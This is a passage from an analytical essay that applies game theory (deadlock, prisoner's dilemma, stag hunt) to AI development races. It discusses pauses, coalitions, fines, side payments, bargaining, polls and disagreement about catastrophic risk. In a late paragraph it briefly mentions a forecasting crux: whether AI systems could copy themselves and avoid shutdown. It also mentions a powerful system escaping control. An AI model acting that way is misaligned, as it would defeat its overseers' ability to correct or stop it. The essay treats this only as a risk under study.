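This inference can fail in a few ways. A company that stops alone may earn a reputation as the careful one, which a joint pause would deny it. The company may have had little choice, if it expected a government order or a lawsuit. Or it may have lost hardly any ground because its researchers could turn to other work in the meantime, in which case the pause is only weak evidence that the company is willing to slow down.

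A company's preference also depends on how long the pause lasts. Suppose that a company loses 1 for each month it pauses if its rivals pause too, and 3 if they keep going. It gains 4 in the first month by repairing the worst faults in its own systems, 2 in the second month, and nothing after that. The company would pause for one month by itself, since it would come out 1 ahead. A three-month pause would leave it 3 worse off if it paused alone but 3 better off if everyone paused, so it would want an agreement. It would prefer racing to any joint pause of more than six months.

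A company with these preferences could pause voluntarily in the spring, campaign sincerely for a three-month joint pause in the summer, and oppose a one-year moratorium in the autumn. Commentators might accuse it of hypocrisy or of changing its mind, even though its preferences had stayed the same.

How a company ends a pause may be better evidence of its preferences than its decision to begin one. If it resumes work once it has repaired its own systems, it was probably responding to a danger it could reduce alone. If it resumes because its rivals never stopped, and offers to stop again as soon as they do, it is behaving like a developer in a prisoner's dilemma. A developer with deadlock preferences about a longer pause would resume work even if its rivals offered to pause too.

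## What happens if only some developers prefer racing?

A single developer that would go on racing even if its rivals offered to stop can defeat an agreement that the others want. Suppose that A has the earlier prisoner's dilemma payoffs and B has the earlier deadlock payoffs:

| One-sided deadlock | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 2, 1 | 0, 3 |
| A races | 3, 0 | 1, 2 |

A and B each do better by racing, whatever the other does, so both race. Mutual restraint would raise A's payoff from 1 to 2 but lower B's from 2 to 1. Each of the other three outcomes leaves at least one of them worse off than the race does, so no agreement about who holds back can suit both. B would agree to hold back only if A offered it something besides restraint.

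The situation looks to A just like a prisoner's dilemma, so A may spend years designing inspections that wouldn't change B's mind. Even if A liked mutual restraint best, as in a stag hunt, it would still race, because B would race anyway and A does badly by holding back alone.

A one-sided refusal to pause doesn't always mean deadlock. In a situation that *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* calls Subversion, the leading state fears catastrophe so much that it pauses whatever its rival does, while the laggard races because it sees a small chance of overtaking. The laggard prefers a mutual pause to a mutual race, but it likes racing alone better than either. It has no reason to sign a treaty because it already gets to race alone, and the leader can't credibly threaten to race if the laggard refuses.

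### Can the willing developers go ahead without the rest?

With more than two developers, those willing to hold back can agree to do so without the others. Zagare (2021), in *Multilateral Arms Races*, sets out when this is worthwhile in an arms race among n states. Each state that holds back loses 1 by doing so and produces benefits of r, which all n states share equally, including any that keep arming. If m states hold back, each of them gets rm/n − 1, which is positive when m > n/r. With three states and r = 2, a state that holds back alone loses 1/3 overall. If two hold back, each of them gains 1/3 and the third state gains 4/3.

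The formula also gives the minimum number of developers who must hold back for restraint to benefit them. With five developers and r = 1.5, that number is four. If one developer races, the other four still gain 0.2 each. If two race, the remaining three lose 0.1 each and would do better to race as well. Even a large enough group is fragile, because each member could do better by racing while the others held back.

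Developers that would rather not race also have to agree on terms. At the Washington naval conference of 1921, the United States and Britain formed a group around an American proposal to fix the tonnage of their fleets and Japan's in the ratio 5:5:3. Japan held out for 10:10:7, but gave way after the other two let it keep a newer battleship and promised not to fortify their bases in parts of the Pacific. When the three met again in Geneva in 1927 to limit smaller warships, the Americans and the British couldn't agree on what parity between them meant, so there was no group for Japan to join.

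All the states in Zagare's game have prisoner's dilemma payoffs. The outsiders prefer general restraint to a general race, and they stay out only to benefit from the others' restraint without restraining themselves. A developer in deadlock prefers the general race, so it has less reason to join later. The formula also gives every state's restraint the same value, which fits AI poorly. If the leader refuses, a pause by everyone behind it will barely delay dangerous systems, but if the only holdout is years behind, the others can pause for a long time without it.

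How long the other developers can pause depends on how the holdout makes progress. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a follower that advances partly through its own research and partly through diffusion, or learning from what the leader has already done. Diffusion closes about a tenth of the remaining capability gap each month, so it helps less as the follower gets closer. In the main example, the follower starts six months behind, and 81% of its initial progress comes from diffusion. If the leader stops, the follower needs 12 months to catch up, twice its original lag. A follower with as much computing power as the leader would need only 4.4 months.

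A willing group in the lead could therefore pause for most of a year, minus the time it needs to restart. It could pause for longer if it slowed the holdout's own research or made its own work harder to copy. If the group slowed down instead of stopping, the holdout would still eventually overtake it if the group progressed more slowly than the holdout's own research, unless the group finished first.

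Gan also finds that restraint by the leader alone can backfire. Two of the rules he examines, including a monthly ceiling on risk, make the leader's systems less likely to cause a catastrophe but raise the total risk to the world. They slow the leader late in the race, when the follower can catch up at a dangerously high level of capability. These results depend on the follower being less careful, because Gan assumes it learns only half as much from its safety research as the leader does. The figures describe an illustrative scenario and don't measure any real country's lead. The explanation of why a stopped leader stays ahead longer than its lag suggests is more reliable than the 12-month figure.

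Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings*, are more hopeful about what a minority can do. In their simulations, populations of 100 to about 1,000 developers work either safely or unsafely, and strategies that earn more tend to spread. When a few developers have many connections and most have few, unsafe development becomes rarer under almost all the conditions they try. They suggest regulators could influence a whole population by intervening with a small part of it.

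But these developers differ only in their connections, not in their payoffs, so the simulations never include a willing majority facing a developer that wants to race. When the final prize far outweighs earlier profits and unsafe developers move 1.5 times as fast, everyone is in deadlock if the risk of disaster is below about 33%. Cimpeanu and colleagues conclude that no regulation is necessary in that range, because unsafe development is better for the developers as a group. The frontier of AI also has only a handful of developers, so one determined holdout near the front can do more damage there than it could among hundreds.

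### Leaders and laggards

The holdout could be the developer in front or one behind it, depending on what restraint does to their present positions. Under a permanent freeze, nobody builds superintelligence but everyone keeps the systems they have, so the leader keeps its advantage. Suppose that the freeze is worth 2 to the leader and −2 to the laggard, that winning the race is worth 10 and losing −10, and that a catastrophe is worth −100 to each. The table gives the value of mutual racing at three catastrophe probabilities:

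| Developer | Racing at 1% | Racing at 2% | Racing at 5% | Freeze |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leader with an 80% chance of winning | 4.9 | 3.9 | 0.7 | 2 |
| Laggard with a 20% chance | −6.9 | −7.9 | −10.7 | −2 |
| Laggard that believes its chance is 50% | −1 | −2 | −5 | −2 |

At a catastrophe probability of 2%, the leader prefers racing. The laggard has a 20% chance of winning the race, so it prefers the freeze, even though the freeze leaves it permanently behind. The leader also prefers the freeze once the probability of catastrophe passes about 3.8%.

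A laggard that overestimates its chance of winning can turn a one-sided deadlock into a mutual one. If it believes its chance is 50%, it prefers racing to a freeze whenever the probability of catastrophe is below 2%. At 1%, both it and the leader refuse the freeze. If the laggard's true chance is only 20%, it gives up a freeze worth −2 for a race worth −6.9.

If a freeze favours the leader more strongly, the laggard can be the one that refuses it, even without making a mistake. Suppose the freeze is worth 5 to the leader and −5 to the laggard, and their true chances of winning are 60% and 40%. At a 2% probability of catastrophe, racing is worth about 0 to the leader and −4 to the laggard, so the leader wants the freeze and the laggard refuses it.

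In these examples, one side's gain from victory or from the freeze is the other's loss, so two sides that know the true odds can't both prefer racing. One of them may still refuse a particular freeze because it expects to do better by racing. With the original chances of 80% and 20%, both would do better under a freeze worth between about 3.9 and 7.9 to the leader, at the laggard's expense, than by racing. The dispute over Japan's demand for 10:10:7 was of this sort, because it was about the terms of a limit and not about whether to have one.

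The size of the lead therefore affects who will sign. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) notes that states' incentives to sign may depend sensitively on the gap between the leading state and its nearest rival. But it assumes that the signatories take the danger from AI as seriously as governments took nuclear war in the 1960s, and that they expect similar economic benefits. Those assumptions exclude two of the most likely causes of a one-sided deadlock, namely that one government doubts the danger or that it expects to gain much more from speed.

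### When each side misjudges the other

A developer can also be wrong about what its rival wants. Plous (1985), in *Perceptual Illusions and Military Realities*, argued that the United States and the Soviet Union had made this mistake about each other. He drew on survey data from the US Senate and from stand-ins for the Soviet political elite, and on both countries' political declarations. He took this evidence to suggest that the two sides saw the payoffs differently, unlike players in a prisoner's dilemma, and that neither saw them accurately. He called this a perceptual dilemma.

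In a perceptual dilemma, each side likes mutual arms reductions best and disarming while the other arms least, but believes the other would most like to arm alone. For *The Nuclear Arms Race* (1993), Plous asked members of the Australian Parliament and the Israeli Knesset to estimate what Soviet and American leaders preferred. He concluded that the superpowers' preferences had resembled a prisoner's dilemma for much of the Cold War, but that a perceptual dilemma by then described the arms race better.

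In a perceptual dilemma, both sides have the preferences of a stag hunt, but their beliefs about each other can lead them to race. With payoffs of 3 for mutual restraint, 2 for racing alone, 1 for mutual racing and 0 for restraint alone, a developer should hold back only if it thinks its rival is more than 50% likely to do so. If it believes that the rival always gains by racing, it races too, and the rival takes this as proof of its own suspicions. Two firms may race even when they know each other's preferences. Fudenberg and Koh find that at intermediate levels of danger, racing and keeping pace with safety are both equilibria, so each firm may race only because it expects the other to.

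Plous's measurements are open to doubt. A senator who would rather see the United States arm alone has good reason to hide it, and the people standing in for Soviet leaders may not have answered as those leaders would have. The Australian and Israeli legislators had less reason to flatter the superpowers, but they could only guess at the superpowers' preferences. Evangelista drew nearly the opposite lesson from the disarmament talks of the 1950s, using them to question explanations that focus on mental barriers to cooperation. If the American government did not want an agreement, clearing up misunderstandings would not have produced one. Plous and Evangelista could both be right, since they studied different decades.

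*Perceptual Illusions and Military Realities*, a second article by Plous (1987), tested a way out of mutual competition. Participants played either a prisoner's dilemma or a perceptual dilemma. They faced a strategy that either matched their moves throughout or cooperated unconditionally at first and began matching later. Both groups kept competing when the strategy only matched their moves. Opening with cooperation led to significantly more cooperation in the perceptual dilemma than in the prisoner's dilemma.

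This result makes sense because a player in a perceptual dilemma only has to learn that the rival is willing to cooperate, whereas a player in a prisoner's dilemma can still gain by exploiting a cooperative rival. The experiment did not include a deadlock, but a player with deadlock preferences would also gain by exploiting the rival, and would not even want mutual cooperation in the long run. Plous later recommended a clear, time-limited series of disarmament initiatives. An AI developer could do something similar by pausing for a month, inviting named rivals to join, and resuming if none did.

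### Testing a rival with an offer

A developer can also learn about a rival without holding back first, by offering it an agreement. The rival's answer is informative only if the agreement is verifiable. If B could cheat unseen, it would sign in either a prisoner's dilemma or a deadlock and then race, because racing alone is worth 3 to it. If inspectors would catch B cheating, signing means accepting mutual restraint, so B should sign only if it prefers that to both developers racing.

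A developer that is willing to cooperate may still refuse an offer because it dislikes the terms, so a refusal doesn't prove deadlock. Suppose A thinks B is equally likely to be willing or unwilling. A expects a willing B to refuse the offer 20% of the time and an unwilling B to refuse it 90% of the time. If B refuses, A should lower its estimate that B is willing from 50% to about 18%. If B accepts, A should raise it to about 89%.

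A can learn more by changing whatever B objected to. If B complains that A's inspectors would see its trade secrets, A can propose neutral inspectors. B should then become more interested if it is willing to make a deal, and otherwise will have to find another reason to refuse. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* assumes that states that believe more strongly in large-scale risk from AI care less about sovereignty and verifiability. If that is right, a government that rejects every form of inspection as an intrusion probably doesn't fear AI very much.

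A developer with deadlock preferences has good reasons to claim that it would stop if others did. The claim can earn it goodwill and shift blame for the race onto its rivals. It may also persuade a trusting rival to hold back first, which would give the developer its best outcome.

A developer risks little by saying it would slow down if every rival did, while Zuckerberg says that the industry doesn't need a slowdown. It would risk more by promising to slow down as soon as three named rivals had signed, even if Meta hadn't. If it had been counting on Meta's refusal, it would then have to slow down or find another excuse. A sincere developer might still object that Meta was too close behind to leave out, so refusing to make the promise would be stronger evidence that a developer prefers racing if the companies left out were far from the frontier.

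## Can enforcement work when developers prefer racing?

A government that can punish developers can stop them from racing whether or not they want to stop. Suppose it fines every developer that races, and none can avoid paying. In the first table for the prisoner's dilemma, a developer gets 1 more by racing than by holding back, whatever its rival does, so any fine above 1 makes restraint the better choice. In the deadlock table, a developer gets 2 more by racing, so the fine has to be above 2.

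| Fine on racing | Prisoner's dilemma | Deadlock |
|---|---|---|
| None | Both race and get 1 each | Both race and get 2 each |
| 1.5 | Both hold back and get 2 each | Both race and get 0.5 each |
| 2.5 | Both hold back and get 2 each | Both hold back and get 1 each |

A large enough fine therefore changes behaviour in both games. It raises each developer's payoff by 1 in the prisoner's dilemma, so both should vote for it, but lowers each payoff by 1 in the deadlock, so both should vote against it. Developers who prefer racing won't consent to enforcement, so the deadlock objection is correct on that point, but enforcement can still restrain them.

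The fine of 1.5 turns the deadlock into a prisoner's dilemma, with payoffs of T = 1.5, R = 1, P = 0.5 and S = 0 after the fine is deducted. Both developers keep racing and pay the fine, which leaves them with 0.5 each, less than the 1 they would get if both held back. They should now welcome a higher fine, because it would let both of them stop racing and stop paying. They would prefer repeal, though, so they would support tougher enforcement only while repeal looked impossible.

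Real penalties are less certain. If inspectors catch only half of the developers that race, the fine has to be above 2 in the prisoner's dilemma and above 4 in the deadlock. It also has to be large compared with the prize. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) simulates a race in which a developer caught being unsafe loses its earnings for that round. If the final prize is close and far larger than those earnings, the penalty hardly matters. In one example, unsafe development dominates even with a 50% chance of detection in every round and a 60% risk of disaster. If the prize is far off, frequent detection keeps unsafe development rare. By the same logic, a fine of a few months' revenue might restrain a company that depends on its current products but not one that expects to build superintelligence next year.

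### Harm to people outside the race

The two tables leave out the public. Suppose mutual racing exposes the public to an expected harm of 5 that mutual restraint would prevent. Two developers in deadlock gain 2 between them by racing, so restraint is better by 3 overall, even though both object to it. Governments limit pollution for the same kind of reason, without claiming that factory owners want the limits. A government that restrained AI developers in a deadlock would likewise be acting to protect other people rather than to benefit the developers.

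Economists often recommend a fine equal to the harm that an activity does to others. Suppose that each developer that races adds 1.5 to the public's expected harm. If both race, the public's expected harm of 3 exceeds the developers' combined gain of 2, so restraint is better overall. Yet a fine of 1.5 would not stop them, because it covers only the harm to the public. In the deadlock table, a developer that switches to racing also lowers its rival's payoff by 1. A fine of 2.5 would cover both harms and be high enough to stop them. The government would also have to charge the fine for racing itself, because after a catastrophe there might be no company left to pay it.

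Han and colleagues warn that regulation can do harm where the racers collectively prefer racing. Under the conditions that gave Cimpeanu and colleagues a deadlock below a 33% risk of disaster, a safety rule would lower welfare in that range. It would raise welfare only at risks between 33% and about 78%, since above that developers choose safety anyway. Welfare here means the average payoff of the racers. The researchers checked that their results hold when a setback hits every racer, but this still leaves out everyone who isn't racing. If a disaster would also kill people outside the race, the racers' preference for racing at a 30% risk would be a poor reason to leave them unregulated.

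The public also loses from delay, because some people will die waiting for better medicine, as Bostrom argues. If restraint spares the public a harm of 5 but postpones benefits worth 4, the public gains only 1, which is less than the developers lose. A government therefore has to weigh the harm from delay against the reduction in risk, as a developer does, but on behalf of everyone. It could reasonably decide to let the race go on. In one respect, though, the public has less to lose from waiting than the developers do. It doesn't get their profits or the glory of finishing first, but its members would suffer as much from a catastrophe.

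### What Americans say about the pace

American polls fairly consistently find that most adults think AI is developing too fast. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports a September 2026 survey of 2,140 adults by the AP-NORC Center for Public Affairs Research, in which 64% said AI in the United States was developing too fast and 8% said too slowly. Among Democrats, 76% said too fast, as did 54% of Republicans. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026), 27% thought the pace was about right. About eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, while slightly less than half said the same about competing with China.

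Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development* describes a December 2025 survey that asked registered voters to choose between a careful approach that manages the risks and rapid progress to stay ahead of countries like China. Eight in ten preferred the careful approach, and two in ten preferred rapid progress. But many people want both caution and a lead over China when pollsters ask about them separately. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports that Americans want to slow AI down but not stop it, and that most also think the United States must develop it faster than China. Someone with these views might oppose a slowdown by America alone but welcome one that included China, as one would expect in a prisoner's dilemma. The pollsters didn't ask about a joint slowdown.

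It is also unclear how much of this caution comes from fear of catastrophe. The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* describes an ABC News, Washington Post and Ipsos survey in which 65% saw a high risk that AI would eliminate many jobs and 33% saw a high risk of human extinction. Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026) reports that in the November 2026 elections, voters approved 40 of 41 ballot measures that limited data centers. But in its own August survey, which asked people to explain their opposition to data centers, 28% mentioned the environment and only 13% mentioned distrust of AI or the industry. A voter who is worried about water might accept the same data center in a state with more of it.

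These polls support the claim that many of the people who would bear the risk have not agreed to it. They can't measure how large the risk is, and they leave out people in the rest of the world, whom a catastrophe would also affect.

### How unwilling developers respond to rules

In a deadlock, every developer gains if a government repeals a rule that restrains them all, so the whole industry can unite against the rule. AI companies' backers already have the money to campaign against such rules. *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026) reports that Leading the Future, a network of political committees set up in August 2025, said it had raised $125 million by the end of that year. Its donors include OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and Andreessen Horowitz.

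Money has not guaranteed success, though. HR NEWS cites an Intercept analysis that found the two biggest AI networks spent $50.7 million on the 2026 primaries, then largely stopped once voters' views on data centers and AI were clear. Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 66% of Americans wanted more regulation and 12% wanted less; majorities of both parties wanted more. A law that the industry opposes can survive if enough voters want it. But developers think about the law every day, while AI is not yet among the issues that voters say decide their votes.

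A developer that can't repeal a rule may evade it, for example by moving its training abroad or splitting a large project into pieces that each fall below a legal limit. It may also stop reporting its own accidents and near misses, which is a serious loss because regulators learn much of what they know about frontier systems from the companies that build them. If the lack of reports cuts the chance of detection from 50% to 10%, the fine needed to stop racing in the deadlock rises from 4 to 20.

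Regulators could still set developers against each other. Two developers in deadlock would prefer to break the rule together, since each would get 2 instead of 1. But a developer that obeys while its rival secretly races gets 0, so it has a strong reason to report the rival. Authorities that investigate price-fixing exploit a similar weakness by sparing the first company that confesses. The same offer might break a pact of silence between AI developers, although it would work less well if only one or two people in each company knew about the violation.

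The binding laws in force or about to take effect mostly punish unsafe practice, not speed. Under the European Union's AI Act, the European Commission can fine the provider of a general-purpose model (one that can do many kinds of task) up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $50 billion in revenue, 3% would be $1.5 billion. The Commission can also require the provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Under the Act's timetable, these powers took effect in August 2026. New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, requires large developers to publish their safety measures and report serious incidents within 72 hours. Its fines reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, which are very small amounts for a frontier company.

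Neither law limits how fast a developer may go, so a company that does its tests and files its reports can race as hard as it likes. The EU's power to keep a model off the market comes closest to a restraint on pace, because a developer shut out of Europe would lose part of the reward for finishing early, but research outside Europe could continue. The White House accord of September 2026 is even less demanding. Its signatories promised to police themselves, and since the accord is voluntary, a company that breaks it faces no penalty except perhaps some embarrassment.

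### States have nobody above them

No government can fine both the United States and China, and the threat to resume racing doesn't deter a state in deadlock. Two such states can reach an agreement only if something changes what they stand to gain from it.

Oye describes several ways of changing payoffs, but many of them would not help when developers prefer racing. A state can buy defensive weapons instead of offensive ones, station troops on an ally's frontier as hostages to its own good behaviour, or publicise an agreement so that breaking it has worse consequences. These steps make it less tempting to exploit a partner or less frightening to trust one. They change the payoffs when only one side holds back, but whether a state prefers mutual racing to mutual restraint doesn't depend on those payoffs.

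Compensation, which economists call a side payment, can change that comparison for an unwilling state. In the one-sided deadlock of the previous section, mutual restraint raises A's payoff by 1 and lowers B's by 1. If A paid B 1 to hold back, neither would gain from the deal. But if restraint were worth 3 to A, it could pay B 2, and each would gain 1. A and B would still need inspections, because either could take the benefits of the deal and race in secret.

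For two states, Oye prefers issue linkage, which combines separate disputes into one bargain. Suppose restraint is worth only 1 to A and costs B 1, but A can also lower a tariff that B dislikes. Lowering it costs A 0.5 and is worth 2 to B. With both measures, A gains 0.5 and B gains 1. Linkage can therefore succeed where cash fails, because the two sides value the tariff cut differently.

Neither method works between two states that both prefer racing, because each would be better off signing the tariff deal without the restraint. Compensation would have to come from others who benefit from restraint, such as countries that share the danger. A government could likewise pay companies to hold back instead of fining them. If restraint is worth 5 to the public, paying each of two developers 1.5 would leave the public with 2 and the developers better off than if they had raced. The payments would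 win the developers' consent, but they might also encourage other companies to announce that they were about to join the race.

### Paying a laggard with technology

*The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022), a preliminary paper, proposes that the leader share knowledge with the laggard in exchange for the laggard stopping its research. In the model, two states do research that brings ordinary benefits from AI and may at any point produce a decisive breakthrough. Nobody knows in advance how much knowledge the breakthrough requires. Research also causes occasional accidents that hurt both states. Under the deal, each time the leader makes a discovery, it gives the laggard an older one. If either state breaks its promise, both go back to racing.

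The laggard gives up its chance of the breakthrough but receives useful technology without having to develop it, and both states suffer fewer accidents. A laggard that would not hold back for nothing might accept these terms. Whether the leader will offer them depends on the size of its lead. In one of Stafford and Trager's examples, the deal works only if the laggard is exactly two discoveries behind. A laggard one discovery behind would rather try to overtake, and a leader three or more ahead is confident enough to keep its discoveries to itself.

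In that example, the harm from losing the race is four times the benefit of winning it. When Stafford and Trager make the two equal, the leader has less to fear and refuses to share, however close the rival is. Higher stakes can therefore make a deal easier, because they give the leader more reason to share with a close rival. If the ordinary benefits of AI are too large, no lead makes both states willing to make a deal.

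A leader can sometimes stop a laggard from racing by sharing technology when paying cash would fail. A laggard that takes one large payment can start racing again. If the leader pays in instalments, its lead keeps growing until the laggard is no longer a threat and the leader has no reason to keep paying. The laggard can foresee this and may refuse the deal from the start. Sharing technology keeps the gap constant, so the laggard can still threaten to race. In other cases, only payments in wealth work.

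The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 is a historical model for the proposal. The first American and Soviet draft only restricted the spread of nuclear weapons, and countries that might soon have built their own objected. The final text promised them help with civilian nuclear technology. Nine states have nuclear weapons today, although about 40 could develop them. The treaty doesn't fully explain this gap, since many of the others rely on a nuclear ally. Stafford and Trager also acknowledge evidence that countries that received civilian help were more likely to seek weapons.

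The same difficulty could be worse for AI, because the knowledge that makes a model more useful may also bring its owner closer to superintelligence. Under this deal, only the laggard holds back while the leader continues towards the breakthrough, so the deal prevents accidents in the laggard's laboratories but not a catastrophe caused by the leader's system. It might suit a cautious leader with a reckless rival close behind, but it offers little if the leader prefers racing. American limits on chip exports also suggest that Washington would rather withhold technology from China than trade it for restraint.

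### Bargaining over the terms

Two states that would both gain from restraint can still fail to agree on what kind. In *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, Fearon models this as a contest of endurance over two possible deals, each better for a different state. Both states prefer either deal to none, but each holds out in the hope that the other will give way. Cooperation can begin only when one of them does, and enforcement doesn't matter until then.

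Good enforcement can prolong this contest. A state that expects a deal to last will hold out for better terms, because it will live with them for years. Suppose that one deal gives the first state 0.7 a year and the second 0.3, that the other deal reverses these shares, and that each state loses 0.2 a year until they reach a deal. If both discount the future at 10% a year and neither gives way at once, Fearon's formula gives an average delay of four years. If they discount it at 5%, and so care more about the future, the average delay is eight years, by which time the AI race could be over.

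The states still need some prospect of enforcement first, because they have no reason to negotiate seriously if they expect that no agreement would hold. Fearon notes that the Soviet Union and the United States could negotiate seriously over missiles only once satellites let each side count the other's missiles.

He also interprets the disarmament talks of the 1950s, which Evangelista regarded as a deadlock, differently. President Eisenhower and his Secretary of State, John Foster Dulles, thought that the arms race was costly, but they expected the Soviet Union to tire of it first. Dulles wrote in June 1955 that the Soviet economy could not match American military output forever, and that the United States should not give up this bargaining power without getting much in return. On this reading, the Americans refused the terms then available because they hoped for better ones.

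Trump's remark that America is ahead and has no reason to "do anything" could also mean that his government is holding out for better terms. Such a government would accept a treaty that preserved enough of its lead, and may be waiting for China to offer one, whereas a government that prefers racing will refuse every form of restraint. A treaty meant to win over a government that is holding out needs different terms, and better inspections alone might encourage that government to wait longer.

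In talks among many countries, a state that holds out risks the others signing without it. France and Germany used this threat against Britain when the European Community was negotiating its single market. The same threat would put little pressure on the United States or China, since an AI treaty without either country would be worth much less.

A shorter agreement may be easier to reach. In Fearon's model, states settle sooner when a deal is short, because they gain less by holding out for a better one. Two governments that could never agree on a permanent limit might therefore accept a one-year pause. But if they expected to renew it every year on the same terms, they would bargain as hard over the first year as over a permanent treaty.

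## Can evidence settle the disagreement about risk?

A developer may prefer racing because of what it believes or because of what it wants. If it rejects a ban because it underestimates the probability of catastrophe, better evidence could show it that the ban would serve its own aims. If it would accept a high risk for the sake of winning, or of living to see cures that AI might produce, it could believe the same evidence and still reject the ban.

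### Deadlocks that rest on a mistake

With the numbers from the first example of a permanent ban (10 for winning, −4 for losing and −100 for catastrophe), a developer's estimate of the risk decides what it would take to make a ban work:

| Catastrophe probability | Racing alone | Ban | Mutual racing | Game | What a ban needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 7.8 | 0 | 0.9 | Deadlock | Compulsion, or a change of mind |
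| 5% | 4.5 | 0 | −2.2 | Prisoner's dilemma | Enforcement |
| 10% | −1 | 0 | −7.3 | Stag hunt | Mainly assurance |

A developer that puts the risk at 2% believes it is in a deadlock. If the true risk is 5%, it is in a prisoner's dilemma, and it refuses a ban in favor of a race worth −2.2 to it. If the true risk is 10%, it is in a stag hunt, and a ban would be better for it than even racing alone.

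If this developer learned that the risk was 5%, it would still race, because it would gain by breaking a ban that its rival kept. But it would now want a ban with penalties for both sides, which it would have opposed before. At 10%, it would keep to the ban willingly if it was sure its rival would too, so the two sides would need inspections more than penalties.

Moderate evidence can be enough if both developers accept it. By Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability, an observation raises an estimate from 2% to 5% if it is about 2.6 times as likely in a world heading for catastrophe as in a safe one. Raising the estimate from 2% to 10% takes an observation about 5.4 times as likely. If only one developer moves to 5%, the result is a one-sided deadlock.

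A developer's values determine how much evidence it would take to change its mind. If it thinks catastrophe is only twice as bad as winning is good, its deadlock lasts until it puts the risk at 13%, so raising its estimate from 2% to 10% would not end the deadlock. A person with the values in Bostrom's model, choosing between superintelligence now and never, would choose never only if they put the risk above 97%. Evidence could in principle change even that person's choice, but it would have to come close to proving that superintelligence would cause a catastrophe.

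Evidence that AI is powerful can raise the value of winning along with the risk. A commenter on *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* expects leaders to start thinking about life extension at about the same time as extinction, since both follow from taking superintelligence seriously. Suppose a demonstration raises a developer's estimate of the risk from 2% to 5% and of the value of winning from 10 to 30. Deadlock then lasts up to a risk of 11.5%, so the developer still prefers racing despite the higher risk.

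As the delay example showed, evidence of a higher risk persuades a developer to support a temporary pause only if it also makes the developer expect the pause to remove more of that risk.

Some governments might change their preference without any new evidence, because their existing beliefs conflict. Katzke and Futerman point out that the case for an American race to superintelligence rests on the assumptions that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage and that states put survival first. If both are true, a rival about to lose the race has reason to attack, and a system that powerful is very dangerous if it escapes control. This argument should give a government that races out of fear reason to reconsider, but not one that doubts superintelligence is possible and wants AI for economic growth.

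### Why don't informed people agree?

In 1976 the game theorist Robert Aumann proved that rational people cannot agree to disagree if certain conditions hold. They must start with the same prior (their probabilities before they see any evidence) and revise it by Bayes' rule. Their current estimates and their rationality must also be common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows them, everyone knows that everyone knows them, and so on without end. If these conditions hold, their estimates are identical, even if they have seen different evidence and never share it.

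Suppose two laboratories both start with a 5% estimate of the probability of catastrophe, and each privately runs a test that gives an alarming result 80% of the time if catastrophe is coming and 20% of the time if it isn't. The first gets an alarming result and moves to 17%, while the second gets a reassuring one and moves to 1.3%. When they announce these numbers, each can work out the other's test result. The two results cancel, and both laboratories return to 5%.

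*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* notes that sceptics doubt how far the theorem applies to real disputes, mainly because people seldom start with identical priors. It may also be hard to make honest estimates common knowledge. This is a serious difficulty for AI developers, because the second laboratory learns little from the 17% estimate if it suspects a sales pitch or a trick to slow it down.

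The same paper's main subject suggests a way for a developer to check its own estimate of the risk. When any one of several parties can act alone, the most optimistic is the most likely to act and also the most likely to be too optimistic. Suppose the true risk is 5% and five developers estimate it at 1%, 3%, 5%, 7% and 9%. Their average is right, but the developer at 1% concludes that it is in a deadlock and can spoil an agreement for the rest. A rational party allows for this, as a sensible bidder at an auction allows for the chance that the highest bid is a mistake. A developer that finds it is less worried than all its rivals should therefore doubt its own estimate.

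The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* describes a 2023 experiment in which 22 well-informed people spent eight weeks reading, forecasting and debating about AI risk. Eleven were sceptics, nine of them "superforecasters", people with unusually good records at predicting world events. The other eleven were experts who worried about AI, recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the project, and by others in the effective altruism movement. The median sceptic put in 80 hours and the median worried expert 31.

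At the start, the median sceptic put the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 0.10%, and the median worried participant put it at 25%. At the end, the figures were 0.12% and 20%, and many participants said they had changed their estimates for reasons other than the arguments. They could summarise the other side's case well, so misunderstanding doesn't explain why the two groups still disagreed. In the model of a ban, a developer who puts the risk at 0.12% would need evidence 25 times as likely in a doomed world as in a safe one to leave the deadlock.

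Both groups thought that AI would probably outperform people at nearly all economically relevant mental work by 2100. They disagreed about how long AI would take to far exceed human abilities in everything, how often AI systems would develop goals that could lead to extinction, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond. The median worried participant expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2045, and the median sceptic in 2450. Over the next thousand years, the groups gave similar chances of a very bad outcome, 40% among the worried and 30% among the sceptics. Much of the dispute was therefore about timing, and a sceptic who expects the danger centuries from now has little reason to want a pause this decade.

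The participants also looked for cruxes, questions due to be answered by 2030 whose answers would change their minds. One of the strongest was whether METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, or a similar group would find that AI could do things like copy itself and avoid shutdown. The organisers expected a top crux to close only about 5% of the gap. Still, the sceptics gave little weight to long theoretical arguments and much more to demonstrations, so a laboratory discovery could narrow the gap more than another debate would.

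Past accuracy does not yet show whom to trust. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* checked 38 predictions from an earlier project by the same institute. Superforecasters and experts did equally well, and both underestimated AI progress.

### Is the dispute about facts or values?

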